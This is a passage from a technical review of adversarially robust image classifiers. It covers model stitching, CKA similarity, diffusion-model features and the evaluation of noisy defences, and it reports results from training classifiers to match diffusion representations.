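The same reasoning explains the table. A robust front keeps an attacked image near its proper cluster, so the joining layer sends it to the right place and leaves little processing for the few standard layers that follow. With a standard front, the attack can push the image into the wrong cluster, where later layers cannot separate it from the images that belong there. When the networks are joined near the input, clusters have not yet formed, so the end network does most of the processing. A standard end amplifies the attack, while a robust end can suppress some of it.

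If this explanation is right, even layers trained on different pictures should be able to replace the last layers. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with ten digit classes. When they trained the joining layer on the front network's dataset, the last layers of a digit classifier could classify CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles with little loss of clean accuracy, and this worked better when the front network was robust. When they trained the joining layer on the end network's dataset, the first few layers were interchangeable too, and a robust end network helped.

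A successful join near the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks share features. At the last layer, success is almost guaranteed because an affine layer followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the join mainly tests whether the front network has already separated the classes.

Balogh and Jelasity find that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle layers, after the low-level processing but before the clusters are well formed. This agrees with the ResNet-18 experiments of Gowda and colleagues, in which adversarially retraining only the two middle stages worked best. The two studies used quite different methods, so their agreement makes the finding more credible, at least for this architecture.

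### Why low CKA and successful joining can coexist

Robust and standard networks have low CKA at almost every depth, yet a joining layer can connect them at any depth without losing clean accuracy. Both results can hold because CKA compares the whole arrangement of the images and gives most weight to the directions of highest variance. Joining requires only that the front network's representation contain the information the end network uses, in a form that an affine map can extract.

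Whether two layers are interchangeable depends on what the joined network is used for, as the earlier example with features a, b and c shows. The front network's layer holds a (horse or truck) and b, and the end network's layer holds a and c (facing left or right). When b and c are three times as strong as a, the layers' CKA is 0.01. If the end network uses only a to name the object, a joining layer can still pass on a, drop b and lose no accuracy. If the end network has to report which way the object faces, no joining layer will help, because the front layer has discarded that information. If an attacker can reverse a in the front network, the joined network has perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

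Bansal and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in practice. Two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with labels and one mostly without, had CKA scores from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but joining them raised the error rate by at most 3 points. Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network to itself and trained the joining layer to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas it averaged 0.92 for the separately trained ResNets they had joined.

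A high CKA can be just as misleading about robustness. According to CKA, clean and attacked images have nearly the same representations in the early layers of a standard network. But when Balogh and Jelasity replaced the early layers of a robust network with standard ones, robustness quickly disappeared as they replaced more blocks. The standard layers evidently pass on something harmful that CKA barely detects.

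Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a formal version of the view that similarity is relative to a function. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither holds information about Y that the other lacks:

$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$$

Here I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known. Testing both conditions requires joining the networks in both directions, since success in one direction does not imply success in the other. For example, when the networks are joined near the output, the combined network stays robust if the earlier layers come from the robust network and the later layers from the standard one, but it gains no robustness if the order is reversed.

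Almudévar and Ortega also prove that similarity for a detailed task guarantees similarity for any coarser task derived from it. For example, two representations that are equivalent for telling dog breeds apart are also equivalent for telling dogs from cats. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the image, so two representations with exactly the same information about the image are equivalent for every coarser task. The reverse does not hold, because two networks can agree on the labels while discarding different details. The result does not directly cover robust accuracy, because the attacker chooses the images in response to the network, but robust accuracy clearly requires more of a network than clean accuracy does.

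*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, can bound the error of a joined network. High alignment can therefore limit this error, but low alignment does not imply that joining will fail.

### What a trained joining layer can hide

A joined network can also succeed when its two halves have almost nothing in common. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, reached high accuracy by joining layers at very different depths of small ResNets. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested a more extreme case, using two networks trained for different tasks. One recognised grey handwritten digits, and the other named the colour of plain squares. They joined the colour network's first layers to the digit network's last layers and used coloured squares to train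 and test the joining layer. The joined network named the colours with 100% accuracy at every depth tested, although the squares contained no digits.

In another test, they attached the first layers of an image classifier to the final layer of a network trained to identify birdsong. The combination classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy. They also replaced the front network with random vectors, grouped into one cluster per class, and fed these into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was below 5% when the vectors entered before the first or second block, 96.6% before the third, and 100% at later points. In a similar test on a digit classifier, accuracy fell as the clusters became more spread out. This is stronger evidence for the clustering explanation than plots of two trained networks.

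Smith and colleagues conclude that successful joining does not show that two networks hold the same information. This weakens any claim, based on successful joining, that robust and standard networks use the same features. It is less of a problem for the results on robust accuracy, which Smith and colleagues did not test. A joining layer can relabel clusters, but it cannot easily undo an attack that has already moved an image from one cluster to another.

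Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, later criticised the training method behind their own 2023 results. They call it *task loss matching*, because the joining layer learns from the labels and is free to produce any activations that lead to the right answer. The alternative, *direct matching*, ignores the labels and makes the transformed activations as close as possible to those the end network would have produced itself:

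$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\big[\lVert T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le i}(x)\rVert\big]$$

The comparison used ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained normally on CIFAR-10. The first test repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used on separately trained copies of a network. The second was an easier version within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The table shows how often each method found the right layer.

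| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, other copy | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 35.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66.4% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% |

Task loss matching often rated another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally receives. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task loss matching from normal ones. The joining layer had produced unusual activations that happened to make the end network give the right answers, much as an attacker finds inputs that make a network give wrong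 ones. Direct matching reached high accuracy only when its activations looked normal.

This weakens the 2023 finding that robust and standard layers are compatible for clean accuracy, because the joining layer may have produced correct outputs from the end network without supplying the features it normally uses. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* compatible. If this permissive method fails, a stricter one is unlikely to succeed. Their other main result, that joining robust and standard networks reduces robust accuracy, is therefore more reliable.

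However, a join can also fail because the joining layer was poorly trained. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined two large vision transformers after the second of 24 layers and tested the result on satellite images. Training the joining layer on labels alone gave 25.1% accuracy, which rose to 51.7% when the layer was first trained to reproduce the end network's final features. The joining layer was a small nonlinear network, so these figures do not carry over directly, but an early join is evidently hard to train. In their main 2023 experiments, Balogh and Jelasity started the joining layer from random weights, which Csiszárik and colleagues had found sometimes leads to poor solutions. The same procedure worked for two robust networks at every depth, so poor training is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Repeating the failed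 cases from a direct-matching start would show how much it contributes.

### A retest with inverted images

Athanasiadis and colleagues retested robust and standard networks in 2026 with a method meant to prevent such false matches. They train the joining layer on training images inverted through the front network, starting from random pixels, and use the end network's responses to those inverted images as targets. If the end network is insensitive to the same changes as the front network, it responds to an inverted image as it would to the original, and the joining layer learns a mapping that also works on ordinary images. If the inverted images are only noise to the end network, the targets are useless and the mapping fails.

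The group first tested the method on a network that had learned to classify images by artificially coloured pixels. With ordinary joining, its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of a normal network. With inverted images, the similarity quickly fell to chance level.

They then compared standard ResNet-18 networks with robust ones trained at ε = 8/255. They measured how closely the joined network's predicted probabilities matched those of the end network, which is a stricter test than accuracy because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. On ordinary images, robust and standard networks were compatible even with direct matching. This supports the 2023 result for these images, because direct matching is much less prone to the problem with unusual activations. With inverted images, robust and standard networks were clearly less compatible, and pairs of robust networks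 were the most similar of all. Results were similar for VGG-16, two sizes of vision transformer, and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

As in the earlier comparisons, inverted images may make pairs of robust networks appear more similar, whether or not they use the same features. This may also partly explain the drop between robust and standard networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are. Their test with coloured pixels comes closest, because they knew in advance which features each network used, but nobody has yet built such a test for robust and standard networks.

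## Diffusion models compared with standard and robust classifiers

The comparisons so far have been between robust and standard networks of a similar kind. This section adds diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise and can be trained without class labels or adversarial examples. If their features still resemble those of robust networks, adversarial training cannot be the only way to obtain such features.

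### Reading a representation from a denoising network

To train a diffusion model, researchers take an image x₀, add random noise of strength σ, and adjust the network D so that its output is as close as possible to the original image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\,\big\lVert D_\theta(x_0+\sigma\epsilon,\,\sigma)-x_0\big\rVert^2$$

Here ε is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, and σ ranges from nearly zero to a value large enough for the noise to hide the picture completely. The trained model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

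To get a representation from a diffusion model, a researcher adds a little noise to an image, runs the network just once and records the activations of a middle layer. Huang and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of diffusion models, using EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. EDM is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid with many channels and then expands it again. They recorded the activations of the block just before the expansion and averaged each channel over all positions, which gave one row of activations per image.

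They set the noise level σ to 0.1, chosen by testing how accurately a linear probe could classify clean images from the features. EDM uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so this noise has a standard deviation of about 13 on the usual 0–255 scale. The noisy image looks grainy but is easy to recognise.

### Why a little noise works best

Features from a diffusion model are usually most useful for classification at a low to intermediate noise level, and less useful with no noise or a lot of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025), explained this with a simplified model of images. Each class varies strongly along a few directions of its own, with variance 1, and weakly along all other directions, with variance δ². The weak variation stands for details that are irrelevant to the class, such as the background.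 If the best possible denoiser knows the class, it multiplies the class directions by ζ and the irrelevant ones by ξ:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2},\qquad \xi=\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}$$

With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the denoiser keeps 96% of the class signal and 50% of the irrelevant detail. At σ = 0.6, it keeps 74% and 10%. More noise therefore gives a cleaner representation as long as the denoiser can still recognise the class. When it can't, it spreads its weight over several classes and the class signal no longer stands out. The ratio of class signal to everything else is approximately

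$$\mathrm{SNR}\approx\frac{C}{K-1}\left(\frac{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,h(w^+)}{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,h(w^-)}\right)^2,\qquad h(w)=(1-\delta^2)\,w+\delta^2$$

K is the number of classes, w⁺ is the average weight on the correct class, w⁻ is the average weight on each wrong class, and C falls slowly as noise increases. Without noise, the squared term is 1. At σ = 0.6, it is about 54 if the denoiser is certain of the class, but it returns to 1 if the denoiser gives every class the same weight. The peak lies between these extremes.

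Real images don't have such tidy classes, but the accuracy of linear probes on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet also rose and then fell as noise increased. The peak depended on whether the diffusion model had memorised its training images. Models trained on only a few hundred CIFAR-10 images memorised them, and their probe accuracy fell as noise increased, without rising first. With 4,096 images, the peak appeared early in training and disappeared once the model began to reproduce its training images.

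Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, found the same peak with a measure that needs no labels. They made several versions of each image by cropping, flipping, recolouring and adding noise. The average representation of these versions is the stable part, and each version's deviation from it is the residual. For each of d directions, λᵢ is the variance of the stable part across images divided by the variance of the residual. The measure, called the invariant contamination ratio, is

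$$\mathrm{ICR}=\frac{1}{1+\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i}$$

If the stable part has on average three times the variance of the residual, ICR is 0.25. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ICR was lowest at about the noise level where a classifier trained on the features was most accurate. The variance of the stable part alone was a less reliable guide to that noise level.

Both studies concern random noise and ordinary image changes. An attacker instead searches for the change that does the most damage, so features that are stable under noise and ordinary changes may still be easy to attack.

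### Do more robust classifiers resemble a diffusion model?

Huang and colleagues used CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, to compare the features of EDM, a diffusion model, with those of the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench that resist ℓ∞ attacks. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to have features more similar to EDM's, but the correlation was weak.

Clean accuracy could explain why the more robust models are more similar to the diffusion model. More robust models on the leaderboard often classify ordinary images better too, and any two networks that represent images well might place the same images close together. To check this, Huang and colleagues also measured each robust model's similarity to a standard network from RobustBench, trained only for clean accuracy. If clean accuracy were the whole explanation, the better robust models should also be more similar to this network.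 The group reports that the better robust models were more similar to the diffusion model than to the standard network, and treats this as a reason to study diffusion features further.

This check does not settle the matter. A higher CKNNA score with one reference network than with another says little about why the scores rise with robustness, because the two references differ in architecture, layer and training task. A more direct test would ask whether robust accuracy still predicts similarity among models with equal clean accuracy. The partial correlation does this, where r is robust accuracy, s is similarity to the diffusion model and c is clean accuracy:

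$$\rho_{rs\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{rs}-\rho_{rc}\,\rho_{sc}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{rc}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{sc}^2}}$$

A weak correlation between robust accuracy and similarity can easily nearly disappear after controlling for clean accuracy. In a hypothetical case where the two have a correlation of 0.4 and each has a correlation of 0.6 with clean accuracy, the partial correlation is only 0.06.

The training data are a more serious problem. Many of the most robust classifiers were trained on large numbers of images generated by diffusion models, a method known as DM-AT. EDM, the reference model in this comparison, also generated the images for the original DM-AT work. A classifier trained on millions of EDM's images might group images as EDM does, whether or not the training makes it robust. Comparing classifiers trained with and without generated images, at similar clean and robust accuracy, would separate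 the effect of the generated images from that of robustness.

The correlation also comes from a single dataset, CIFAR-10. Klabunde and colleagues compared classifiers on ordinary photographs and found that the link between robustness and similarity did not hold consistently across datasets, so this weak trend may not appear elsewhere. The CKNNA result is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but poor evidence that robust networks converge on diffusion features.

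### Variety and stability

Huang and colleagues then compared three sets of CIFAR-10 features, from a standard classifier, an adversarially trained one and the diffusion model. They used two measures that Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola had introduced in 2020 for networks trained without labels. Both treat representations as points on a sphere, so each representation h(x) has length 1. In their usual form, with x_adv for the attacked version of x and y for a different image, the measures are

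$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{align}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb E_{x,y}\,e^{-2\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert^2}$$

*Alignment* measures how far apart two versions of the same image are. Wang and Isola used altered copies, such as crops, while Huang and colleagues used a clean image and its attacked version. *Uniformity* measures how evenly different images spread over the sphere. Both formulas are losses, so lower values are better and indicate more alignment (a smaller distance between the clean and attacked versions) or more uniformity (a wider spread).

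Adversarial training made features move less under attack (higher alignment) but made them less varied (lower uniformity). Diffusion features also moved less than those of the standard network and were noticeably more spread out.

The distance between a clean image and its attacked version should be judged against the typical distance between different images. Li and colleagues found that the alignment loss got worse during diffusion training on CIFAR-10 while both the generated images and the ICR improved, because the features were spreading out. Scaling every representation to length 1 removes differences in overall size, but the representations can still be crowded together on the sphere. Suppose a clean image and its attacked version have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so their squared distance is 0.1. If different images typically have a cosine similarity of 0, their squared distance is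 2, twenty times as large. If they typically have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared distance is 0.2, only twice as large.

Crowding therefore makes the robust network look more stable than it would if its features were as spread out as the other models' features. The diffusion model's features are more spread out than the standard network's, which makes it look less stable. They still moved less than the standard network's, so the diffusion model's advantage over the standard network is probably real.

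The diffusion model's greater variety is less surprising, because a classifier does not need to preserve differences between images of the same class. A perfect ten-class classifier could place all images of a class at one point and the ten points as far apart as possible. One pair of images in ten would then have a distance of zero, and the uniformity loss could not fall below about −2.2. Images spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere reach about −4. A diffusion model has to reconstruct the background, pose and colour as well as the object, so it cannot merge the images of a class. Comparing it with a network trained without labels by another method would show how much of the variety comes from denoising rather than from the absence of labels.

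### Sensitivity to fine detail

Earlier work, including the 2022 study of ResNet-20, had found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on broad shapes and less on fine detail. Huang and colleagues tested whether diffusion features share this property. They trained a linear probe on the frozen diffusion features, then attacked the probe and both classifiers with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They used a Fourier transform to split each perturbation into spatial frequencies, averaged the strength of each frequency over images and colour channels, and rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1.

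Attacks on the standard classifier contained the most fine detail. Attacks on the diffusion probe contained less and looked more like attacks on the robust classifier. The result could have been different, because masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, reportedly rely more on middle and high frequencies and become less robust than standard networks after adversarial training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the noise in diffusion training explains the difference. This is plausible because random noise hides fine detail first, as natural images contain much less of it than coarse structure.

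The result was less clear on ImageNet. The standard vision transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but it still relied on middle frequencies more than the other two models did. The ImageNet diffusion model also works on compressed images, and the network that compresses them could affect which frequencies an attack uses.

Because the frequency maps are rescaled, they show the shape of each spectrum but not how much damage an attack does. Two models could have identical maps even if one resists large attacks and the other fails under the smallest ones.

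### Accuracy as the attack grows

The group therefore measured how the probe's accuracy fell as ε increased. They fixed the noise added to each image so that an attacker could calculate exactly how the model would respond. The probe resisted small attacks better than the standard classifier did, but at larger values of ε it was much less robust than the adversarially trained classifier.

Random noise of about 13 levels per pixel value does little to hide an attack limited to 8 levels if the network is sensitive to the attack's direction. The noise has no preferred direction, so its typical size along any one direction is only 0.05 on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack that uses its whole budget has a length of 1.74 on the same scale.

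The probe and the classifiers differ in training as well as features, because the probe is a single layer trained on top of a frozen network, whereas every layer of both classifiers was trained for the task. Frozen features from other networks trained without labels would be a fairer baseline for judging whether denoising itself provides the resistance to small attacks.

### A stronger claim and its re-evaluation

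Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They froze diffusion models trained without labels and added a small classification head, either one linear layer or one attention layer, which they trained on ordinary images. They claimed that this gives meaningful robustness with very little computation, although less robustness than the best adversarially trained networks have.

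In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise step runs from 0 to 1,000, and higher steps add more noise. On the usual schedule, step 30 corresponds to a σ of about 0.11, close to the noise level that Huang and colleagues used. All four heads take their input from the same block of the diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean | 20-step PGD | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, step 10 | 81% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 4% |
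| Linear head, step 30 | 77% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Attention head, step 50 | 81% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 46% |
| Attention head, step 90 | 73% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56% |
| Standard vision transformer | 97.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0% |

The linear heads look robust under PGD but lose almost all their accuracy under AutoAttack. The attention heads were about 12 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. This cannot happen if both use the same settings, because APGD is one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

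Different test images could contribute to this. The AutoAttack figures are all whole percentages, as they would be in a test on 100 images. Random noise is another likely cause, because the classifier adds fresh noise each time it processes an image. An attack that succeeds with one draw of noise may fail with the next, and the gradient that guides the attack also changes with each draw.

An attacker can reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over m draws of noise before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

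$$g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta;\,\epsilon_j),\,y\big)$$

Here f(x + δ; εⱼ) is the classifier's output for the attacked image with noise draw εⱼ. Averaging over m draws keeps the part of the gradient that all draws share and shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√m, so 16 draws cut it to a quarter. When Huang and colleagues applied a simple attack of this kind to the attention head at step 50, accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

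Most of the reported robustness in that case therefore came from an attack that mishandled the noise. The remaining 17.3% is only an upper bound, but it is still well above the standard transformer's score. It is also consistent with the fixed-noise test, in which diffusion features had some resistance but much less than adversarially trained ones. A precise comparison with other networks is difficult because Yagoda and colleagues do not state a perturbation budget for these results.

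The same problem affects their findings about the noise level. Accuracy under the stronger attacks peaked at around step 150, although clean accuracy began to fall at much lower steps. With a 20-step PGD attack, the attention head scored 2% at step 10, 25% at step 30 and 39% at step 90, while its clean accuracy fell from 88% to 73%. More noise may remove details that the attack needs, but it also makes the gradients less reliable. Repeating the test with averaged gradients would show whether extra noise makes the features more robust or only harder to attack with the usual methods.

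The same difficulty arises with *diffusion purification*, a defence that adds noise to a possibly attacked picture, cleans it with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this defence against an attacker who knows the exact noise, and found that it relies on randomness to keep the attacker from finding the most effective attack directions, which adversarially trained networks do not need. Researchers should therefore fix the noise or average over it before comparing the robust accuracy of diffusion features with that of an adversarially trained network.

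## Training robust classifiers to match diffusion representations

The weak correlation between robust accuracy and similarity to a diffusion model could come from clean accuracy or from training on generated images. Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by training classifiers to match diffusion features and checking whether they became more robust. They did this with both ordinary adversarial training and DM-AT, which adds generated images to the training data.

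### Adversarial training with generated images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, introduced the form of DM-AT used here. They used a version of EDM that generates images of a given class to produce 5 million CIFAR-10 images, then scored each one with a standard classifier. They kept the top-scoring 20% of each class, 1 million images in total, and trained networks with TRADES on three real images for every seven generated ones. An epoch still covered 50,000 images, so the extra data did not lengthen training. For generated sets larger than 1 million, they used every image.

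The main benefit was an end to robust overfitting, as their results for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack show:

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

This network gained little beyond 500,000 images, but a larger one trained for longer on 50 million reached 70.7% robust accuracy. Better image quality also helped, up to a point. When EDM removed the noise in only five steps, which produces crude images, robust accuracy was 57.8%. It rose to 62.8% with ten steps and 63.4% with twenty.

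### The matching loss

DM-AT uses only the diffusion model's pictures. Diffusion representation alignment (DRA) also uses its internal features. For each training image x with label y, the usual attack produces an adversarial example x̂, and the classifier turns it into a representation h_cls(x̂). The diffusion model receives the *unattacked* image with a little noise, together with the label, and produces its own representation h_diff. A small three-layer network p, called the projection head, converts the classifier's representation into a prediction of the diffusion model's. The loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the two:

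$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DRA}}=-\cos\big(p(h_{\mathrm{cls}}(\hat x)),\;h_{\mathrm{diff}}(x+\sigma\epsilon,\,y)\big),\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DRA}}$$

L_AT is the TRADES loss, computed on real images alone or on the DM-AT mixture. The weight λ is 1.2, so raising the cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the total loss by 0.24. Huang and colleagues chose this λ in a trial on CIFAR-100 and kept it for the other datasets. The classifier and the projection head are trained together, while the diffusion model's weights stay fixed.

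The finished classifier needs neither the projection head nor the diffusion model. It adds no random noise to its inputs, so AutoAttack can test it without the problems that affected classifiers built directly on diffusion features. Most of the training time goes to the repeated attack steps, so matching adds about 4% to the total on CIFAR-10.

The classifier gets the attacked image, but its target comes from the clean one, so the loss rewards features that stay stable under attack as well as resemblance to a diffusion model. Because the target is fixed, training changes only the representation of the attacked image. This is also how the half of the closeness penalty that caused little conflict in Waseda and colleagues' experiments works.

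The projection head also makes the match less strict. Like a joining layer in stitching, it can map one network's features to the other's even when the two networks arrange images differently, as long as the classifier's features contain enough information to predict the diffusion model's. Huang and colleagues analysed the trained classifiers with measures other than CKNNA, so the experiment tests the effect of this training signal but leaves unclear how much the similarity itself rose.

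### Gains in clean and robust accuracy

Matching improved both kinds of accuracy in every setting that Huang and colleagues tested. The table shows some of these results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/2 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean, without DRA | Clean, with DRA | Robust, without DRA | Robust, with DRA |
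|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AT | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | DM-AT, 1 million images | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | DM-AT, 20 million images | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | DM-AT, 50 million images | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | DM-AT, 1 million images | 68.34% | 69.85% | 35.72% | 36.27% |
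| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | AT | 71.91% | 74.53% | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | DM-AT | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | DM-AT | 74.67% | 76.86% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The improvements are small but probably real. Wang and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 five times with 1 million images, and the standard deviation of its robust accuracy was only 0.12 points. The ImageNet comparisons are the fairest, because Huang and colleagues trained both versions three times themselves. They relied on other groups' published figures or networks for most of the CIFAR-10 baselines.

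Much of the gain in robust accuracy comes with the gain in clean accuracy. Of the images that the WRN-34-10 classifies correctly before the attack, 65.3% stay correct under AutoAttack without matching and 64.7% with it. The share changes from 75.6% to 75.7% for the ViT-B/2, and from 73.0% to 73.9% for the ConvNeXt-B with DM-AT. Matching therefore seems to make the classifier better at recognising images in general, with little change in how often an attack overturns a correct answer. This comparison may understate the effect on robustness, since the images that a network only just learns to classify are probably the easiest to attack. It is also unusual to raise clean accuracy without losing robustness.

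Matching helped more against attacks that the networks had not trained on. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, the accuracy of the ConvNeXt-B trained with DM-AT rose from 43.5% to 47.6%, and the share of its correct answers that survived the attack rose from 58.5% to 62.4%.

Other changes to training can match DRA's gains against ℓ∞ attacks. With 1 million generated images, Wang and colleagues' network reached 63.96% accuracy under attack after 800 epochs, close to the 64.09% that DRA reached after 400. IKL, which modifies the TRADES loss, reached 57.15% on the WRN-34-10 without generated images and 67.75% on the WRN-28-10 with 20 million. DRA's lead over both is clearer in clean accuracy.

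As of December 2026, no group other than Huang and colleagues appears to have published a replication. Their code is public.

### Which targets help

To test whether a classifier would benefit from any extra target computed from clean images, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with another classifier. They trained the encoder half of the same U-Net to label images containing the same amount of noise, and it became about as accurate as a linear probe on the diffusion features. Matching this target gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, below the 64.09% for the diffusion target and the 63.35% for DM-AT with no matching.

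So adding an extra loss is not enough to help, even when the target has learned to handle noise and classifies well. Huang and colleagues conclude that the generative training objective is critical, which is plausible, but their control differed from the diffusion model in several ways. The noisy classifier learned from one noise level rather than many, and it could discard everything except the class, which the labels already provide, whereas the diffusion model had to preserve the details of each picture. Testing a network trained on noisy images without labels, but by some method other than denoising, would separate the effect of denoising from that of preserving detail. The diffusion model also receives the correct label as an input, which may make its features a cleaner guide to the class, and withholding the label would be a simple way to check this.

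*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that adding diffusion-style noise in training and testing raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 21% to 78%. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different classes. Yet when Huang and colleagues used their noisy classifier as a target, the matched network became more sensitive to medium and fine detail. Matching the diffusion model reduced sensitivity overall, most strongly for coarse structure. A network trained to match one that relies on shape evidently need not acquire the same preference.

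On ImageNet, the group tried three targets trained without class labels: DINOv3, a large vision transformer; MAE, a masked autoencoder; and CLIP. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with λ lowered to 0.1. They suggest that features learned without denoising are not stable enough when the input changes. However, the collapses do not show how useful the features would have been if training had worked. With λ at 0.1, the matching term can change the total loss by at most 0.2, so the failure may have more to do with optimisation than with the content of the features. Even the diffusion features worked well only after Huang and colleagues suppressed two channels of the ImageNet diffusion model that had abnormally large activations.

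CLIP features can guide adversarial training under other conditions, as they do in FARE, one of the robust versions of CLIP discussed earlier. According to *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE trains the image network with a loss based on the ℓ2 distance between image features, whereas TeCoA uses captions. FARE's training is stable, possibly because it starts from CLIP's own weights or because it does not have to satisfy a TRADES loss at the same time.

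The diffusion model does not have to be trained on the same dataset as the classifier. Matching Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on web images, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks from 63.35% to 63.60%, compared with 64.09% for EDM. This gain is barely larger than the variation between runs, but accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 66.7% to 68.7%. Stable Diffusion was trained on far more images than EDM and still helped less, so exposure to more images cannot be the main reason matching works. It may have helped less because its training data differ from CIFAR-10, or because it works on compressed images and normally handles much larger ones.

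The amount of noise made little difference to robust accuracy, which stayed between 63.9% and 64.3% as σ varied from 0.05 to 0.5, even though the larger value adds noise of about 64 levels per pixel. At least in this comparison, diffusion features worked better as a target for matching than as a starting point for training. When the diffusion encoder was adversarially trained with a classification head and without generated images, it reached 87.8% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy, below the WRN-34-10 trained with matching.

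### Are robust features easier to separate?

To find out what matching does to the features, Huang and colleagues used a method from research on *superposition*. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than 100 features if their directions overlap slightly, but then each active feature also produces a weak signal for the others.

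An attacker might exploit this overlap. Suppose a feature for "horse" overlaps with each of 50 other features by 0.1. If an ordinary image fully activates two of them, they add 0.2 to the horse signal, which the network can learn to ignore. If an attacker raises all 50 by just 0.2, they add 1.0, as much as a horse would. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability more than tripled in small artificial networks as superposition formed, but is tentative about extending this to real networks.

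In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in both. Their artificial network compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and then tries to recover them, which lets the researchers measure superposition exactly. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about half as much in the robust network as in the other.

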